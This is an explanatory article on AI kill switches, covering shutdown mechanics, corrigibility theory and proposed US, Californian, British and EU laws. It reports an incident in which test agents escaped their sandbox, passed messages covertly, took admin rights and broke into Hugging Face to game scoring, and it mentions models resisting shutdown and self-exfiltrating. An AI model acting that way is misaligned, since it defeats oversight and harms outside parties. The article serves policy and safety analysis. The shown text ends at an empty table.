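# Kill switches for AI models: what they can stop once a model is deployed, copied or stolen

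## What a kill switch is, and what it has to stop

A kill switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any means kept ready to halt the model in an emergency, whoever holds it. Similar devices exist in older industries, where nuclear reactor operators can force a rapid shutdown and stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, used those precedents to argue that AI companies should prepare ways of restricting or withdrawing a model after its release. An AI model has no single physical switch, though. The company would have to disable or throttle a number of technical processes, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

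Companies have withdrawn models before. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it, so withdrawal caused little disruption. Other companies now use models in their daily work, and some models act without a person approving each step. In July 2026 an OpenAI system under test got out of its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged this, two congressmen introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill, which is not yet law, would let the Department of Homeland Security order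 a company to halt a model.

### One model in several places

A hypothetical company has trained a model and sells access to it. Training produced a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. The company keeps one copy of the weights in each of three data centres and a fourth in storage as a backup.

A copy by itself does nothing. To serve customers, the company starts instances, which are running processes that answer requests from a copy of the weights; say two hundred in each data centre. The instances perform inference, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as producing outputs from an input by applying what the model learnt in training. The company now has one model, four copies and six hundred instances, and an order to turn off "the model" could mean any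 of these. In this example, the company is both the developer and the provider, which is whoever runs a model and offers it to users. Often these are the same firm, but a cloud company may run a model that another company trained.

One customer is a wholesaler that has built an agent, meaning a model connected to tools and a control program so that it can act over many steps. The control program runs on the wholesaler's own server. It sends an incoming email to the model, carries out the step the model's reply calls for (such as looking up stock, placing an order or paying an invoice), then sends back the result and requests the next step. The control program also holds the passwords for the mailbox and the bank, and usually the record of the task so far. Any of the six hundred instances can therefore take the next step, so killing the one that took the last step doesn't stop the agent.

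### Four meanings of "shut it down"

Suppose the agent starts paying invoices for goods that nobody ordered, and the wholesaler calls the provider to ask for a shutdown. That request could mean any of four actions, which leave very different things running.

The mildest is to cut users off. The provider disables the wholesaler's account, and the agent stalls when its next request is refused. The provider can also cut off everyone except users it has cleared in advance, such as an emergency service. O'Brien and colleagues call this allowlisting. The provider can reverse any of this by changing settings. But the six hundred instances keep running, and the provider's own staff and test programs can still use them. In the July incident, the model that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released, so closing customers' accounts would not have stopped it.

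Stopping inference means ending the running processes or, more crudely, cutting power to the machines that host them. Nobody, including staff, can then get an answer from those instances. All four copies of the weights survive, so the provider can start again from them once it has found the fault. This is a reversible shutdown, meaning the provider can restore the model with little lasting loss.

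Everything outside the provider's buildings keeps running, however, and the wholesaler's control program will retry. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio advises businesses to arrange alternative models so that they can keep working through a shutdown. If the wholesaler has done so, its control program will pass the half-finished task to another company's model. That may do no harm if the first model was at fault, but if the fault lay in the instructions, such as a malicious email the agent had read, the second model may well continue where the first stopped.

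For that case the wholesaler needs to revoke the agent's access to tools and accounts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines revocation as immediately invalidating an agent's active credentials, such as an access token, to end its session. The bank then refuses the agent's next payment, whichever model proposed it, while the model keeps running for other customers. This works best if the agent has its own credentials, because the bank cannot tell the agent from the wholesaler's bookkeeper if both log in with the same password. The paper describes tokens that carry separate identifiers for the agent and the person who authorised it, which should let the bank block the agent without locking out the bookkeeper.

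*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates revoking an agent's authority as harder than closing a departing employee's accounts. The events it says should trigger revocation include a leaked credential, a changed prompt, the removal of a tool and an abnormal pattern of calls. An agent may also have given part of its authority to sub-agents, in which case somebody has to find their credentials too. The paper distinguishes four states of an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. A suspended agent has lost its powers, but its identity and records remain, which helps anyone who has to reconstruct what it did.

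Deleting every copy of the weights removes the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues call this decommissioning and include physical destruction under the term. If the example company wipes three data centres but forgets the backup, it has only paused the model, because it can restore it from that copy. If it wipes all four copies, the developer would have to train the model again, and for models within the scope of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the computing power used in development costs more than $100 million. Investigators would also lose what they most need to examine, so the bill requires a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights. Neither deletion nor any other action on the model can reverse invoice payments the bank has already been instructed to make.

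### Who holds the switch

As long as only the provider runs the model, it can close accounts, stop instances and delete copies on its own authority. The exception is the agent's credentials, which in this case the wholesaler and its bank control. A government can order the provider to act, although DW notes that this still relies on the company's cooperation. Customers seem less able to stop an agent. Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and ITPro reports that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells data-security software and so has an interest in a high figure, but even half that figure would leave many agents without a tested way to shut them down.

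Once others hold copies of a model's weights, the developer can no longer shut down every copy by itself. It may license the weights to a partner that runs them on its own machines. The partner can then stop its own instances, and a contract can oblige it to do so. Or the developer may release the model as open weights, which anyone can download. Each downloader can then stop only their own copy, and nobody can stop them all. Taking down the file doesn't affect copies already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues confined their framework to models whose developer, or another upstream party, still controls access, and wrote that for open-source models the restrictions are "largely unenforceable". Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, on laptops and in data centres, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

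People may also take the weights without permission (exfiltration), or the model may take them itself (self-exfiltration). Whoever holds a stolen copy won't want to cooperate, and after self-exfiltration there may be no human holder. Stopping the copy then falls to the owner of the servers, the network operators and, as a last resort, the power companies, along with the states that can compel them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks the measures they could take by severity. The lightest isolate particular systems, heavier ones deny computing power or split up networks, and the heaviest shut down critical infrastructure. Shutting down critical infrastructure would do catastrophic damage to bystanders, which Gruetzemacher would accept only to prevent an existential outcome. He has in mind the worst cases, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control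 and regaining control is extremely costly. A stolen copy on a criminal's rented server would call for much milder measures.

A leak of one company's model can force another company to withdraw its own. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional case in which one company's model weights leak, and people use the leaked model to devise attacks on the filters of a second company's more capable model. The second company cannot patch the holes fast enough, so it withdraws its model. The leaked model stays in use because nobody can withdraw it.

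### Why the halt should not depend on the model's aims

People want shutdown as a fallback for when other safeguards have failed. The difficult case is a model whose aims have turned out wrong, because whether it stops when asked depends on those aims. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explained in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a capable system does better at almost any goal by staying switched on, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections despite that incentive, and they left open how to build one.

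*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found that a machine has an incentive to leave its off switch alone if it is trying to serve a person, is unsure what the person wants, and believes the person is a roughly rational judge. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average and switching itself off is worth 0, but letting the person decide is worth 6 on average, because the person will veto the plan if it is bad.

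But, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, the machine must already be trying to serve the person, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across the range of situations the paper considers.

In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers disagree about how much this shows. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the tests so far give little reason to expect models to resist shutdown in situations where their actions would lead to catastrophe. He also finds the theoretical argument for expecting resistance incomplete, since a system may have several goals, and respect for what people want could outweigh its reasons to stay on.

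The builder of a kill switch does not have to decide whether Thorstad is right. A switch that works from outside the model, on processes, power and credentials, takes some upkeep even if he is right, but it will be badly needed if he is wrong. The model must not be able to tamper with the switch, and an agent with administrator rights on the machines it runs on may be able to. Soares and colleagues would not have relied on such a switch alone, because they thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could.

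### Notice, decide, execute, confirm, repair

Every shutdown follows the same steps: notice, decide, execute, confirm and repair. These closely resemble ordinary incident response in computer security, which O'Brien et al. and Gruetzemacher both used as a model for their own stages.

In the example, the bookkeeper or the bank may notice the problem. Someone with authority then has to weigh the harm of letting the agent run against that of stopping it, and choose among the acts described above. O'Brien and colleagues would let an automatic trigger do this where failures happen quickly. Execution has to reach every instance or credential concerned. The time to stop runs from the first harmful action to the last, so it is the sum of the time taken by detection, decision and execution. If the agent pays one false invoice a minute, and the people involved need an hour to notice, 25 minutes to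 decide and 5 to execute, 90 payments go out, of which a faster switch would have prevented at most five.

Confirmation means checking that the system has stopped, because a forgotten test instance or a sub-agent with its own token can easily keep running. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the department then verifies this itself. Gruetzemacher warns of a harder case, in which a contained system leaves dormant copies on other devices and starts up again when the containment ends. He therefore recommends that responders eliminate the threat before they relax any containment measures.

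Repair includes fixing and testing the model, reconnecting its customers, and dealing with what the agent did before it stopped. Some of those actions are reversible, meaning that someone can undo their effects with acceptable effort and expense. For example, the wholesaler can cancel an order that the supplier has not yet dispatched. But a payment to a fraudster who has since emptied the account probably can't be recovered.

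## What the bills require a developer to be able to shut down

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The idea returned in 2026, in two bills in the U.S. Congress, an amendment to a British bill and a set of recommendations from Newsom's administration. None of these is law. The European Union has a law on stopping and withdrawing AI systems, but it works quite differently. The texts differ most on which copies of a model a developer must be able to stop and who can order a shutdown.

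### California's "full shutdown"

The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is usually known as SB 1047. It would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

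The final text of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as ending the operation of three things: the model's training, the model itself if a developer controls it, and all derivatives that a developer controls. Derivatives included both unmodified copies and fine-tuned ones, whose weights someone has adjusted by further training. The hypothetical company with four copies and six hundred instances would therefore have had to be able to end its training runs and every instance, including any that only its staff use. It could have reversed the shutdown later, because a file in storage isn't operating and the company could therefore have kept all four copies of the weights.

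The summary at the head of a spring 2024 draft called for a full shutdown "of the covered model". The California Legislature then inserted the words "as defined", and by the time the bill passed, the definition covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The bill's opening findings don't explain that limit, but open weights are the most likely reason for it. Without the limit, a developer could have complied only by never publishing its weights, so the shutdown rule would have effectively banned open weights. However, the limit also means that the duty doesn't cover the copies that are hardest to stop.

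SB 1047 did not define "controlled", so it left open whether the term covers copies that a business partner runs. A court might well find that the developer controls those copies if a contract lets the developer demand that the partner stop running them, but the answer is much less clear if the contract only licenses the weights for a fee.

The definition also excluded stolen copies, but other provisions of the bill covered theft. Developers had to protect the weights against sophisticated attackers and report any theft or escape of the weights to the state's Attorney General as a safety incident. They also had to describe in detail when they would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they carried one out.

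California later enacted a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main requirement, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis, is that large developers write, publish and follow a framework for handling specified high-risk situations. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond. But the state still has no power to order an immediate shutdown.

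### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill keeps SB 1047's $100 million threshold for computing power and adds a revenue test. To be covered, a company and its affiliates must have had at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also run the technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. Companies that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

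If "such technology" in the revenue test means a single model, every company's newest model escapes the duty in its first year, because a model released in March, for example, earned nothing the year before. The drafters presumably meant a company's large models taken together. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would write the detailed rules, could fix this. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, CISA would determine which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

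A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology. CISA would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The list doesn't mention an agent's credentials.

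The bill also doesn't define "shut down". The term must mean more than stopping inference or ending access, because the bill lists those separately, along with suspending a system. An emergency order to shut down can't require deleting the weights, though that would be a natural reading, because the company has to preserve them. Perhaps the drafters meant an end to all operation, including training and internal use, as in SB 1047. CISA could settle this by rule. The binding requirement is due within 90 days of enactment, but CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build the capability three months before they see the official advice on what it involves.

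The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
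- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Theft of the weights by people is not on the list, although SB 1047 had counted it as an incident.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". For deaths and economic damage, that is too late to prevent the first harm. It matters less for the other incidents. For example, a model that hides its actions from a monitor gives grounds for an order, perhaps before it has hurt anyone. The bill doesn't cover a danger that has not yet produced an incident, such as a newly discovered way of getting a model to help with cyberattacks. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, described it as letting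 the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in describing the graduated measures that CISA should consider making companies prepare, and doesn't make it a ground for an order.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Some exclusion is sensible, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and shouldn't face an emergency order each time they succeed. But OpenAI could claim this exclusion for the Hugging Face break-in, which Roll Call quotes it as saying happened "during an internal evaluation". The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that another company's servers are not one. OpenAI could answer that its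 evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

That is a serious weakness in a bill its sponsors offered as a response to that incident. They claimed that it also addresses the case of June 2026, when export controls led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This claim is doubtful too, because the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards, and such a finding is hard to fit into any of the four kinds of incident.

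### From the order to the fine

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could include any of the four actions. The U.S. House bill would then require the company to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The company would have to do these things "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no fixed deadline for the halt itself.

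The bill is much more specific about how a company can object. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington. But the bill doesn't make an order expire or require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed.

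Companies have up to 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, so the emergency order could come two weeks late unless the government hears about the incident from someone else.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for breaking the provisions on emergency orders. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the larger fine is about fifteen times its average daily revenue of $1.4 million. For a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models, it is less than an average day's revenue. If the order stopped all of that business, ignoring it would cost less than obeying it, at least until the Attorney General obtained a court order. The Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing. Without a deadline for the halt, the parties could also argue about when the violation began.

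If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill doesn't count it as a violation. That is reasonable for a late form, but the clause also seems to cover a kill switch that fails during an emergency because of a software fault, provided the company repairs it in time. If so, companies would have less reason to find such faults beforehand.

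### Other proposals, and the law in Europe

The AI Emergency Button Act, a simpler bill from Republican senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, as Anews reported, so the Senate never voted on the merits. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two other Senate proposals, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

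California's new recommendations go further than either bill in Congress. They come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November 2026 report by four experts whom Governor Newsom had asked how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models before they cause more harm. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

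The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reported that companies would prepare these protocols with their cloud providers to cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would test the protocols periodically, checking among other things whether a model can resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The company would have to act first, and the state would step in only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the company could not or would not act.

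Several features of the plan fill gaps in the House bill. The state could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, without waiting for an incident. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger passes. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. The deadline for reporting serious incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe.

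All this needs legislation, and legislators could propose new bills from 7 December 2026, according to the CalMatters article *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

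In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in May 2026. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* described it as a power to turn off data centres as well as AI models in a dire emergency. The bills in Congress rely on a company to shut down its model, so they don't work on copies outside that company's control. An order to a British data centre could stop any copy running there, whoever had put it there, but it would also stop everything else in the building.

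The EU AI Act (2024) is law, but its duties take effect in stages, with those for high-risk systems last. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This stops one system in one workplace, while the underlying model stays available to everyone else. Article 93 is closer to a kill switch because it allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. In product regulation, where these remedies come from, withdrawal ends further supply, while recall can extend to disabling what customers already have.

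### One model under three texts

To compare what the bills cover, suppose that the hypothetical company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $150 million of computing power to train its model, and that the model earned it $600 million last year. A cloud partner also sells the model from its own data centres and earned $200 million from it. A customer has paid $50,000 to fine-tune a version, which the company hosts. The last two rows of the table describe alternative cases. In one, the company publishes the weights and strangers run them. In the other, a thief copies the weights to a rented server.

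| Where the model runs | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | California's 2026 recommendations, as Al Bayan reports them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own service | Yes, including training and internal use | Yes, with all four capabilities | Yes; the state can order a halt if the company fails to act |
| The cloud partner's service | Only if the company "controls" the partner's copies | Unclear for the company; the partner earns too little to have its own duty | Yes in principle, since the company must plan containment with its cloud providers |
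| The customer's fine-tuned version, hosted by the company | Probably, as a derivative that the company controls | Yes, if it counts as part of the company's technology | Probably, by stopping agents and restricting access |
| Published weights on strangers' machines | No | No, unless a company sells them as a service and meets the revenue test | The report concedes that such copies are hard to disable |
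| The stolen copy | No, but the company must report the theft | No; theft by a person isn't even a covered incident | Hard to disable, for the same reason; tests look for ways the model could copy itself out |

The cloud partner's row would change if the partner earned $600 million instead of $200 million. The House bill would then cover it directly, and the Secretary could order it to stop without going through the developer. The drawback of the threshold is that several smaller partners below it could together run many instances with no duty of their own.

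SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability, even if they were not developers. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down the resources that customer was using to train or run models. Because this duty concerned customers' models, it would not obviously have applied to a partner selling the model on its own account. It could have applied to a stolen or downloaded copy, but only if whoever ran the copy rented that much computing power, which is far more than one rented server provides.

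The "probably" for the fine-tuned version under SB 1047 comes from careless drafting. The bill counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this could exclude a version fine-tuned for $50,000, and nearly every other customer's version too. The legislature more likely meant the $10 million to describe the upper limit. Either way, the company would no longer have controlled a version that the customer had moved to its own servers. A customer that spent enough on fine-tuning to pass the limit would have become a developer itself, with its own duty to be able to shut the model down.

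The House bill would also treat self-exfiltration differently from theft. A model that gained access to its own weights without permission would meet the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, so the Secretary could issue an order. But the order would bind the company, which may have no way to reach the escaped copy. In practice, the order would stop the copies that had not escaped. TJ Marlin, who heads the AI security firm Guardrail Technologies and supports the bill in principle, told Computer Weekly that it "controls providers, not crime" because criminals can run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of any U.S. order.

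### Who should be able to order a halt

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches without having made clear who would decide to activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Current proposals assign that decision in at least three ways. Lieu and Moran would let a federal department give the order, Kennedy would leave the decision with the company, and the California panel would have the company act first and the state act only if the company fails.

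Kennedy's bill would allow a fast response, because the company has the monitoring data and its staff can act without waiting for three senior officials to consult. But a company loses revenue by halting its own product and may persuade itself that the alarm is false, and under the bill nobody could overrule it. The California arrangement seems the best of the three here, since the company acts first and the state steps in if the company refuses. The state has to hear about the trouble in time, so the shorter reporting deadline matters as much as its power to intervene.

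Paul rejected the mandate altogether. He wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy refused as another delay. In The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy calls his own bill imperfect but necessary. The House bill's thresholds largely address Paul's worry, because no doctor's practice would come near them. But the bill also covers companies whose systems merely incorporate a large model, so a medical software company with $500 million in revenue from such a system could have the same duty as OpenAI.

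Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about abuse of the shutdown power than about the paperwork. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that a mandated kill switch over any information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he sees a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The article also mentions a 2010 proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because people feared for free speech. The House bill has some safeguards against abuse: a finding that an incident has occurred, a report to Congress and review in court. But it also creates a power much like the one Thierer fears. Companies must be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms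 of service, and an emergency order can call for this. A proportionality requirement limits this power, but a narrower clause would be safer.

The best reply to Thierer is that the government already has a kill switch of sorts. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and because the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it had to suspend the models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that this exposed an enormous power over frontier AI with no coherent legal standard for its use. The government would keep that power whether or not the House bill passed. The bill would add a procedure with a defined trigger and a right of appeal, but an administration that found that procedure inconvenient could still use export controls.

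Thierer also doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about government orders, given the 15 days for reporting. His objection doesn't apply to the duty to maintain the switch, because a company that has built one can use it within minutes of noticing trouble, without an order.

He also argues against the duty itself, saying that companies would settle for the legal minimum, "a sort of false baseline of safety", when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This is plausible for a requirement as vague as "shut down", but it assumes that customers can tell a good switch from a bad one, and few can test a provider's switch. Some supporters instead use competition as an argument for the requirement. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network said in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can shut down their agents "will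 ship faster" and win customers from those who can't. If that were wholly true, companies would build good switches without a law. The case for a mandate depends on the harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face, who are not the developer's customers and have no contract in which to demand a switch.

His last objection is that American developers would carry a burden that Chinese ones escape. He compares AI to drones, where years of approvals held back American companies while China came to dominate the market. The comparison fits this bill poorly, because the bill doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. On its face, the bill also covers foreign companies with enough revenue, though the United States would find it hard to enforce an order against servers abroad. The burden on American developers would grow if customers began to prefer foreign models because no U.S.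 official could switch them off, and the June suspension may have led some customers to consider this.

Marlin pointed out that a shutdown mechanism at every major AI company would be a target for people who want to steal it, forge an order or hold it for ransom, so the mechanism needs strong authentication and auditing. The House bill provides for audits after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. However, it has no rule on how the company should check that an order is genuine before stopping a service that hospitals or power companies may rely on.

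## Noticing trouble and deciding to stop in time

The time it takes to stop a model consists of detection, decision and execution, and a better switch shortens only execution. Detection ends when someone who can act learns of the trouble, decision ends when someone gives the instruction to halt, and execution ends when the harmful actions stop.

Staff can see an alert and misread it, and people can disagree about which action was the first harmful one. Both problems arose when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

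### The alerts before the attack

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the trouble back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through that server. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the server for messages, as well as some forbidden internet access. The report doesn't mention anyone halting a run as a result.

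On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. Although the responders now knew most of what they needed to know, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

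The report doesn't give their reason. Perhaps the link to ExploitGym reassured them, because an agent scanning a network during a hacking test can look as if it is just doing the test.

A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. On 5 July responders found that the agents had created an administrator account. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and closed the hole they had found. The responders of 27 June had identified the message board, but the incident response leaders did not know about it or what it implied. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and other agents soon found a new way to leave messages on it.

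A halt on 27 June might only have postponed the attack. OpenAI paused its tests in early July, and the agents got out again within about a day of the restart. Staff had fixed a flaw in the software but not the agents' tendency to look for flaws. Whoever approves a restart needs to know why the system misbehaved, and the people who approved this one seem not to have known.

### Four and a half days in July

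The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. During the first two days, the agents took over a machine rented by another company's customer, used it as a base, and collected Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's table of events, secrets from Hugging Face's production systems were first disclosed at 04:38 on 11 July, and the agents ran their first command on those systems at 16:07.

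METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could get passing scores on impossible tasks, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions.

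Hugging Face also had trouble noticing the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of the company's security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority, so the signals were not connected while the attack was under way. They may have been easier to miss because 11 and 12 July were a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company finally detected the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security signals and look for connections between them.

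The company cut the agents off on Monday 13 July, almost 58 hours after they first took secrets from its production systems. Closing one route at a time was apparently not enough. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the intruder rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed a route.

### Who halted the agents

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems, but it couldn't halt the agents, which were running at OpenAI. METR found that some agents, after their stolen credentials stopped working, planned in their reasoning to wait until the service recovered.

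Many of the other agents had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of those on the message board ended at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because it saw no agents discussing a time when their budgets would all run out, but it could not establish the cause. OpenAI's table of events has no entry for that time. If someone at OpenAI ended those runs for an unrelated reason, the largest single drop in the number of attacking agents was accidental. The remaining agents continued the attack and downloaded Hugging Face source code almost a day later.

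On 19 July, OpenAI deliberately halted runs for the first time since the break-in. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity involving the same internal server, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Some of that day's trouble came from agents running on another internal model. These agents had found keys left behind by the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

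At that point OpenAI still didn't know that it was responsible for the break-in. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. This match helped OpenAI identify the intruder as its own agents.

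OpenAI took longer to stop the research model itself. It reported that all workloads of that model's family were shut down by 23 July, but also said it stopped all training and inference related to the model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. These dates come only from OpenAI, because METR's agreement with the company did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident.

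### What an hour of delay allowed

Hugging Face's reconstruction spans just under 108 hours, so 17,600 actions come to about 163 an hour. According to noze, the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July, when they were mostly looking around, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they got in. The busiest day, 11 July, therefore averaged 320 actions an hour. The table applies both hourly rates to several delays, including the reporting periods in the laws and proposals described earlier.

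| Delay | Actions at the average rate | Actions at the rate of 11 July |
|---|---|---|
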